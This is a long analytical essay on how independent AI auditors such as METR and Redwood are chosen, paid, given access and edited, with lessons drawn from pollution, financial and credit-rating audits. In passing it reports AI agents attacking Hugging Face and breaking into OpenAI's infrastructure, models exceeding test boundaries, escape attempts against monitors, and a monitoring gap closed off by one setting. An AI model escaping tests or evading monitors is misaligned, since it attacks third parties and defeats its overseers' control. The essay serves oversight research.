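Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it evaluates to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Anthropic directly funds the work of Faculty, its first embedded evaluator. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and the lack of a settled funding system.

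A ban on outcome-based pay stops an auditor's findings from changing its fee on the current contract, but they can still affect whether the developer hires it again. Even under such a ban, an evaluator that earns $1 million a year from each of four developers would lose a quarter of its revenue if a harsh report drove one away. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position may wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

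METR avoids that problem by relying mainly on donations. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. But it also accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense, according to a reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

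That is less than 1% of the new commitments, so METR could probably have paid the bill itself. Donations would not have solved the larger problem, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model or the company's internal logs.

### Control of access

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's two auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In Jefferson Public Radio's report, she asked what they avoid saying as a result.

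A company that controls access can also choose what investigators examine, so even honest investigators can miss the larger problem. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to one week of the agents' activity and let the researchers study the logs only in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agreed scope excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

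METR and Redwood praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express. This pressure is hard to resist because the motive isn't selfish. A researcher may sincerely believe that softening one report will lead to five more investigations.

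### METR's account of its own working terms

METR was unusually open about these pressures in its Frontier Risk Report, the study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because under earlier arrangements it had to submit some reports for approval.

The companies still had a lot of influence. Each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about itself. METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

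METR wrote that it needs strong working relationships with companies, and that this need influenced both the study's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Any careful reviewer drops weak claims, but the report becomes biased if the reviewer applies a lower standard to claims that favour the company. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same standard to both kinds of claim. Suppose a reviewer has ten criticisms and ten favourable points, and is sure of only six in each group. If the reviewer publishes those six criticisms and all ten favourable points, the report makes the company look better than the evidence supports, even if every sentence is true. There is no evidence that METR did this, but readers couldn't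 tell if it had.

A relationship can bias someone's judgement in this way even without payment. A reviewer who will need the same employees' help next month has a reason to choose the milder of two accurate words. The reviewer also hears the company's explanations every day and may hear from its critics only occasionally. The company doesn't have to ask for anything, and the reviewer may not notice the effect, because each small decision seems reasonable by itself.

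METR stands by its conclusions, and its later work is evidence that the pressure to avoid giving offence has limits. In October it called Anthropic's case on misalignment "far from adequate". Good relationships also help reviewers get evidence, since employees are more likely to explain a confusing file to someone they trust. A more distant auditor might feel freer to criticize but find fewer problems.

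### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two anonymous people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

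Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, though it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies are compatible with the sources' account, since Anthropic was describing its current talks and a company can have a lot of control over a report through redactions alone.

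METR published its own proposals the next day. CNA reports that it wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and be transparent about redactions and limits on access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would have the right to make narrow redactions to METR's findings but not to veto them. The talks with OpenAI ended in November with separate agreements between the company and its four assessors. Some of these agreements restrict publication more tightly.

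Private interviews matter because the companies had discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluators. A researcher is less likely to mention a suppressed test result when a colleague from the company is in the room.

A company can also influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but emphasis can change what readers remember. For example, a report could describe the same test result as "the monitor caught 45 of 50 escape attempts" or as "one escape attempt in ten succeeded".

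Evaluators can at least describe what a company removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none had affected METR's conclusions. Readers of such a list know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement that it wasn't important.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

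An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

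Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports these accounts.

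OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. In the full statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also promised to keep working with outside assessors. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group.

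The company did not publish its evidence, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to auditors, because an employee who doesn't know which conversations are allowed is safest saying little. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups.

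The three safety researchers OpenAI fired asked the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi calls this an important early test for the company. The request is modest, and OpenAI could meet it without revealing anything about the dismissals. A rule that lets Apollo's team talk only to approved employees is clear, but it doesn't help employees who aren't approved.

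### Staff, shares and donors

METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI laboratories. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work at a developer. A researcher who may later apply to a developer has a reason not to antagonize it. But former employees can be severe critics. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021, is now the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry.

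People also move between evaluators. Ryan Greenblatt worked on the Hugging Face investigation as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. This shows how small the field is, though it doesn't tie him to a developer. Two evaluators that seem to confirm each other's findings may share people and ways of thinking.

Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher who holds $2 million of a developer's stock leaves to join an evaluator. A harsh report on the developer that lowers its share price by 5% would cost the researcher $100,000. Apollo's rule would keep this person off the evaluation. The researcher could also easily remove the conflict by selling the shares.

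METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote that METR was open to money from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including any made at their direction.

There is less evidence that evaluators and developers share donors. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes the foundation Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic. METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy as a donor, though its list of donors ends with "many others".

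Donors can also push an evaluator towards harsher findings. In Tani's account, OpenAI complained to NBC News because a group that warns about AI risks had helped fund the fellowship that paid an NBC reporter. A company could make a similar complaint about an evaluator whose donors fear an AI catastrophe and might prefer alarming results.

### A shared picture of risk

METR helped propose safety frameworks, which most major developers have since adopted. When it reviews a developer's assessment under such a framework, it is partly examining a method it helped create. It can spot a badly worded survey, as it did at Anthropic, but may be less likely to ask whether a framework built around dangerous capabilities is the right approach.

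Regulators may share the assumptions of developers and their auditors. METR has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control. METR's expertise makes it a sensible choice, but a developer, its reviewer and its regulator could all miss the same danger if they learned what to look for from the same people. METR mainly studies whether developers are losing control of AI agents, so its reviews are unlikely to reveal that a model discriminates against job applicants or harms teenagers' mental health.

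Auditors and developers may have good reasons to agree that loss of control is a serious risk, so their agreement doesn't prove undue influence. But money and formal rules can't remove the tie that shared views create. An auditor with public funding and complete access could still ask the same questions as the developer. Hiring people from other fields would help more. Khlaaf, for example, objects that AI companies often ignore established safety and security practices from other industries.

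### Why developers want confidentiality and choice

To keep evaluators from carrying know-how to a rival, developers have discussed barring those embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but worsen the shortage of specialists. If the rule applied to whole organizations, METR couldn't work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could easily repeat its four-company study.

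Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, probed its systems in early May and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a code name.

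OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. After such incidents, a developer could also reasonably refuse an evaluator who can't contain a model.

There is also a practical argument for letting developers choose their reviewers. As long as outside review is voluntary, a company that can't refuse a reviewer or protect its secrets may decline review altogether. METR may have had to make the concessions in its Frontier Risk Report to get four competitors to take part.

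These arguments strongly support requiring good security from every evaluator, but they give less support to letting the company alone decide who meets the requirement, because it could use security as an excuse to reject a critic. Khlaaf points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The hardest cases are those where the secret itself is evidence of danger, such as a new training method that makes a model harder to monitor. Someone without a stake in the company would have to decide what the public can know.

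### What disclosure leaves untouched

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, and an incident at Epoch AI shows how it can help. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult math problems, but a contract stopped Epoch AI from revealing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Most of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems didn't know about the funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

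OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had managed more than 2%. The company had already seen many of the problems and solutions, though it had promised verbally not to train on them. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and warned readers to treat the score with caution, but OpenAI would still have had the problems. A better safeguard was Epoch AI's plan to check the score on a separate set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

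The same limit applies to every tie between auditors and developers:

| Tie | What disclosure can reveal | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | Who chose the firm and approved its team | The company can still replace a critic |
| **Money and free models** | Who paid, and how much | The auditor still needs the next contract or the free access |
| **Access** | What the auditor requested and the company refused | The evidence is still missing |
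| **Editing** | Where the company made redactions, and why | Readers can't see the text or detect milder wording |
| **Staff, shares and donors** | Past employers, shareholdings and gifts | The auditor may still hope for a job at the company |
| **Shared picture of risk** | Which risks the audit covered | Nobody has asked the other questions |

Disclosure also leaves readers to work out how much a tie mattered. METR's readers know that it left out some unflattering claims, but not how many or about which companies, so they can't correct for the omissions. Disclosure may even put honest reviewers at a disadvantage, because METR, by admitting its compromises, looks less independent than a firm that made the same ones without disclosing them.

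Open Philanthropy asks the staff who investigate its grants to declare relevant relationships with family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and to update the list every year. Evaluators could adopt the same rule. But the field is so small that many of the best candidates would have something to declare, and excluding all of them would leave too few people to do the work.

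Disclosure is most useful to someone who can act on it. The AI Office, for example, could consider close ties when it scores an evaluator's independence. Members of the public who learn about the same ties can only trust the report less. Removing the ties would require changing who chooses auditors, pays them and guarantees their access.

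## Which arrangements could make auditors independent?

Most rules on auditor independence restrict an auditor's ties to a developer but let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Evidence from other industries suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor would help more, as long as somebody also checks the auditor's work. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

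### The rules so far

| Rule | What it requires | Ties it cuts | Main ties it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code** (in use) | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer; freedom from its control in reaching conclusions | Ownership, management, control over conclusions | Choice of evaluator, hope of future work |
| **EU Regulation 2026/1755** (in force, for experts the Commission appoints) | The Commission weighs shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months | Choice of auditor, control of access; recent contracts in part | Later jobs, shared views |
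| **California's AB 1405** (from 2029) | No interest likely to impair independence; no review of one's own work; a 12-month wait for former staff who worked on the subject | Shares, self-review, recent employment | Choice, payment, jobs after the audit |
| **Illinois's audit clause** (from 2028) | An "independent audit" by a third party, with a right to the necessary materials | In-house auditing, some control of access | Choice, payment |
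| **AEF-1** (voluntary) | No control by the developer; no pay that depends on results; disclosure of conflicts | Outcome-based pay, control over methods | Choice, access, conflicts that the evaluator discloses but keeps |
| **Brundage and colleagues** (proposal) | No shares for lead auditors; no heavy reliance on one client; waiting periods in both directions; standard contracts | Shares, most job-switching, dependence on one client | Choice and payment, until a new funding model replaces them |

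Only the EU's rules for the European Commission's own experts take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with every developer, not just the one under evaluation. If an evaluator tested a model for Anthropic in March, officials would have to consider that work when choosing someone to examine an OpenAI model in December, though they could still appoint the evaluator. The developer can object to an expert in writing but can't pick a replacement.

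The definition in the EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, sounds stricter, but it doesn't specify when a fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 2% of its revenue from a developer would probably pass, and one that earns 90% would probably fail. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. That is hard with only about 5 to 15 frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues think AI auditing may need a higher limit, or auditors that also have clients who aren't frontier developers.

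California's legislators weakened their rules on auditors joining companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an early draft barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer the day after signing a favourable report. Under the law, reasonable pay from the audited company is not in itself a conflict of interest. Licensed accountants don't have to follow the state's list if they comply with their profession's own standards.

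*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Illinois clause requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The word "retain" means that the developer both chooses and pays the auditor.

Outsiders will struggle to check compliance with many of these rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had to judge the independence of existing evaluations from outward signs because the contracts were confidential. California will help a little because, according to Mondaq, the verification organizations it credentials must report every year on funding that could affect their independence.

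### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid these auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

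They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed three things at once:

- **Assignment:** a random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- **Back-checks:** independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the audit.

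In the second year, auditors in the reformed group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't just come from using more honest firms.

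The plants then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is the most important result for AI, because an accurate audit is of little use if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's regulator had legal limits to enforce and could close a plant that greatly exceeded them.

The experiment can't show how much each of the three changes contributed. Assignment alone would probably have achieved less. In the previous section's invented example, assignment would cut the lenient firms' share of the work from three-quarters to half, but it wouldn't make those firms any stricter. The back-checks were meant to do that.

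### Financial auditing before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Until 2002, American audit firms mostly policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. They could also sell consulting to the companies they audited. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. When Enron collapsed the following year, investors learned that its accounts had hidden large debts. Andersen would have risked losing $52 million a year in fees if it had challenged those accounts earlier.

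Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner who leads an audit must hand over the role after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being checked, now hires the auditor. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the act created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them.

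Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors who faced inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but it fits the results of Gujarat's back-checks.

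It hasn't made audits reliable, though. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also prepare for an inspection if they know it is coming. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because senior staff had used leaked lists of planned inspections to improve their files. An AI regulator would have to keep its selection secret, which is harder when there are only a few audits to choose from.

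### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than those of Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

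The incentive became more dangerous when banks started selling complex securities built from mortgages. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

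Apart from the problem of who paid them, the credit rating agencies relied on models that badly underestimated how many homeowners would default at the same time. An agency with no commercial ties would have made many of the same mistakes if it had used the same model. AI auditors could also share mistakes if they all relied on the same test and AI systems had learned to recognize it.

### Assignment by a regulator

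When a regulator assigns the auditor, the auditor doesn't risk losing a client over its findings. Suppose six firms can test for biological risk. The regulator rules out one that recently advised the developer and another that has no free staff, then picks one of the remaining four at random. Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer object if it could document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not request a firm it preferred.

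An official who assigns auditors could bias an audit by choosing a lenient auditor to protect a national champion, or a hostile one for a company the official dislikes. A lottery makes this harder, but may match a developer with a firm that knows little about its systems. Kalkar and colleagues therefore prefer an independent committee that compares firms' plans for the work and considers price only among firms that first pass a check of their expertise and security.

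Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person", and can either appoint the reviewer itself or let the bank do so. The bank pays in both cases. An AI regulator could similarly appoint auditors only after an incident or when it distrusts a developer's choice, which would require far fewer staff than assigning every audit.

Assigning auditors to developers works only if developers have to let them in. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave. Assignment also needs lasting political support. In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, and to create one unless it found a better system. The commission studied the idea but didn't set up the board.

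### A pooled levy

In a levy system, every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors. An auditor who criticizes a developer loses no income, because the developer owes the same levy whatever the report contains.

By the previous estimate, a year of thorough audits for ten developers would cost about $45 million. If the developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.045% would raise that amount. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay $225,000, while one with $50 billion would pay $22.5 million. The larger company would supply half the fund and could threaten to withdraw if the levy were voluntary, so the levy has to be compulsory.

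Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier companies to pool money in a common AI Assessment Fund. Its weakness is that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would get the fund started. Kalkar and colleagues would give neither developers nor auditors any role in governing the fund. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

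Their own design has a useful counterpart to Gujarat's back-checks. The fund would keep a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original auditors could veto. Auditors would be paid as they completed agreed stages of an audit, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since a bounty on faults would encourage them to exaggerate. Kalkar and her colleagues work for organizations in the evaluation field that could receive money from such a fund, but these safeguards would limit evaluators as well as developers.

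A compulsory levy can still give the industry influence. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but Congress has to renew the system every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry each time. A permanent levy set by a public body would avoid these negotiations.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This arrangement works best for ordinary harms. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for research into the difference.

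### Mandatory rotation

Rotation limits how long an auditor works for the same company. An auditor who will soon have to leave has less reason to protect the relationship and knows that a successor will look through the files.

However, a new auditor knows less about the company. Italy has long required companies to change audit firms. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Mara Cameran and colleagues found that audited earnings there were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later.

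Short auditing terms could be a bigger problem in AI, where METR and Redwood needed a third visit to OpenAI to correct a basic misunderstanding of the agents' messages. A team that needs three months to learn a developer's systems would spend a quarter of a one-year term learning them, but about 8% of a three-year term.

Rotating firms also requires enough qualified firms. If there were only two, auditing two developers, each would soon return to its old client and might avoid offending it. Rotating individuals, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for lead partners, seems more practical for now. One or two members of a resident team could leave each year while the others kept the team's knowledge of the company. This would weaken personal loyalties but not the firm's interest in keeping the contract.

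### Resident examiners

Banks and nuclear plants have inspectors who work on site. Charnock and colleagues want something similar at AI companies, mainly to give auditors better access, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so changing a single setting avoided it. METR wrote that some of the faults it found would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

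Working on site doesn't make examiners independent. They see the people they inspect every day and may come to share their assumptions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that employees may move sensitive conversations to channels that examiners can't see. Even a large team with legal powers can miss a great deal. The main US bank regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information out of its reports and that the examiners hadn't followed up on warning signs.

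An auditor needs an employer outside the company, a term the company can't cut short, and someone to report to if managers ignore a finding. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious concerns to the board first and, if other measures fail, eventually to a government body.

### Public inspectors

Developers do not choose government inspectors, pay them directly or control their access, because the inspectors have legal authority and are funded by taxes or a levy. Inspectors still face political pressure and may hope for a job in the industry.

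More inspections don't necessarily improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second Gujarat experiment, in which the same four economists doubled the rate of official inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the inspectors' usual visits, which targeted plants they already suspected.

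These results are compatible with the first experiment. The first experiment randomly assigned auditors to plants, while the second randomly chose which plants received extra inspections. An AI regulator could assign auditors at random and still send its own few specialists wherever a report, an incident or a whistleblower suggested trouble. That would suit the EU's small AI Office better than inspecting every model in turn.

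### Legal protection for independent researchers

Some researchers don't need a developer's invitation, because they test products that anyone can use. But they risk a lawsuit or a closed account if their tests break the developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection, and recommended a safe harbour, a legal guarantee for good-faith research.

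This arrangement removes the developer's control over who may test, and allows tests that an invited auditor can't do properly. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company's system for detecting misuse across several accounts. If the company knows which accounts belong to the testers and treats them differently, the test reveals little about how the company would handle a real attacker.

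A criminal could claim to be doing research to get the protection of a safe harbour, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice. Somebody outside the company would therefore have to define good practice and settle disputes. Researchers with only public access can't examine unreleased models or internal records, so a safe harbour can add to an audit but not replace one.

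### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger change. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm whose clients failed to meet the required outcomes.

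Suppose the government decided that no model may break into outside systems during testing. One private regulator might require sealed networks, and another might monitor agents live. If live monitoring was just as safe and delayed research less, developers would move to the regulator that used it, and the government would not have had to design either method.

Private regulators could also compete by being lenient, as the rating agencies did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, which requires officials who can measure outcomes and are willing to shut down a regulator that large companies depend on. Escapes from testing happen often enough to count, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient regulator of biological risk could keep a perfect record for years.

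California's verification organizations resemble this arrangement, except that developers don't have to hire one. Mondaq reports that under SB 813, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from a model but doesn't decide it. That gives developers a reason to look for the auditor most likely to write a favorable report. The state could counter this by repeating some audits itself before letting the certificates carry much weight in court.

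### What would still work with few auditors and no agreed measurement?

Regulators can assign auditors even when very few exist. If only one firm understands a risk, choosing an auditor by lottery is pointless, but the firm still gains some independence when a regulator hires it, because the developer can no longer replace it with a more lenient auditor. However, nobody else can easily judge the quality of the firm's work.

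Pooled payment also works with few auditors, but strict limits on auditors' past employment and revenue require a larger supply and could exclude half the field. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical tasks while someone without such ties leads the audit and signs the findings.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a technician could put a probe into a chimney the auditor had already tested and compare the two readings. A second AI team can rescore 200 answers, confirm that staff tested the model customers received, or count how many staged escapes a monitor caught. But it can't measure whether Anthropic's misalignment risk is "low". Regulators could therefore penalize auditors for misreporting facts, but should be slow to penalize them for a judgement that another expert disputes. Basing pay on accuracy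 would be reasonable only for factual findings.

When there are few audits, inspectors also have to repeat a larger share of them to catch falsified reports. If inspectors repeat one audit in five, they have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of an auditor's ten falsified audits, but only a 49% chance if the auditor does three audits a year and falsifies them all. Repeating half of the audits would raise the 49% to 88%. Inspectors could save time by repeating only the test or record on which each conclusion most depends.

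Gujarat also had a legal pollution limit, so a truthful report that a plant exceeded it gave the regulator grounds to act. Independent AI auditors won't have the same effect while developers set their own thresholds.

Regulators could also test these arrangements before making them permanent, as Gujarat did. Fifteen developers, each tested on four compulsory risks, would need about 60 outside tests a year. If signatories of the EU Code agreed, the AI Office could randomly select 30 of these tests, assign and pay the evaluators for them, and let developers hire evaluators for the rest. A separate team would then repeat the key measurements in all 60. If evaluators hired by developers missed a serious problem in 40% of tests and assigned evaluators did so in 10%, one year would probably be enough to show the difference. If the rates were 20% and 10%, it would take about seven years.
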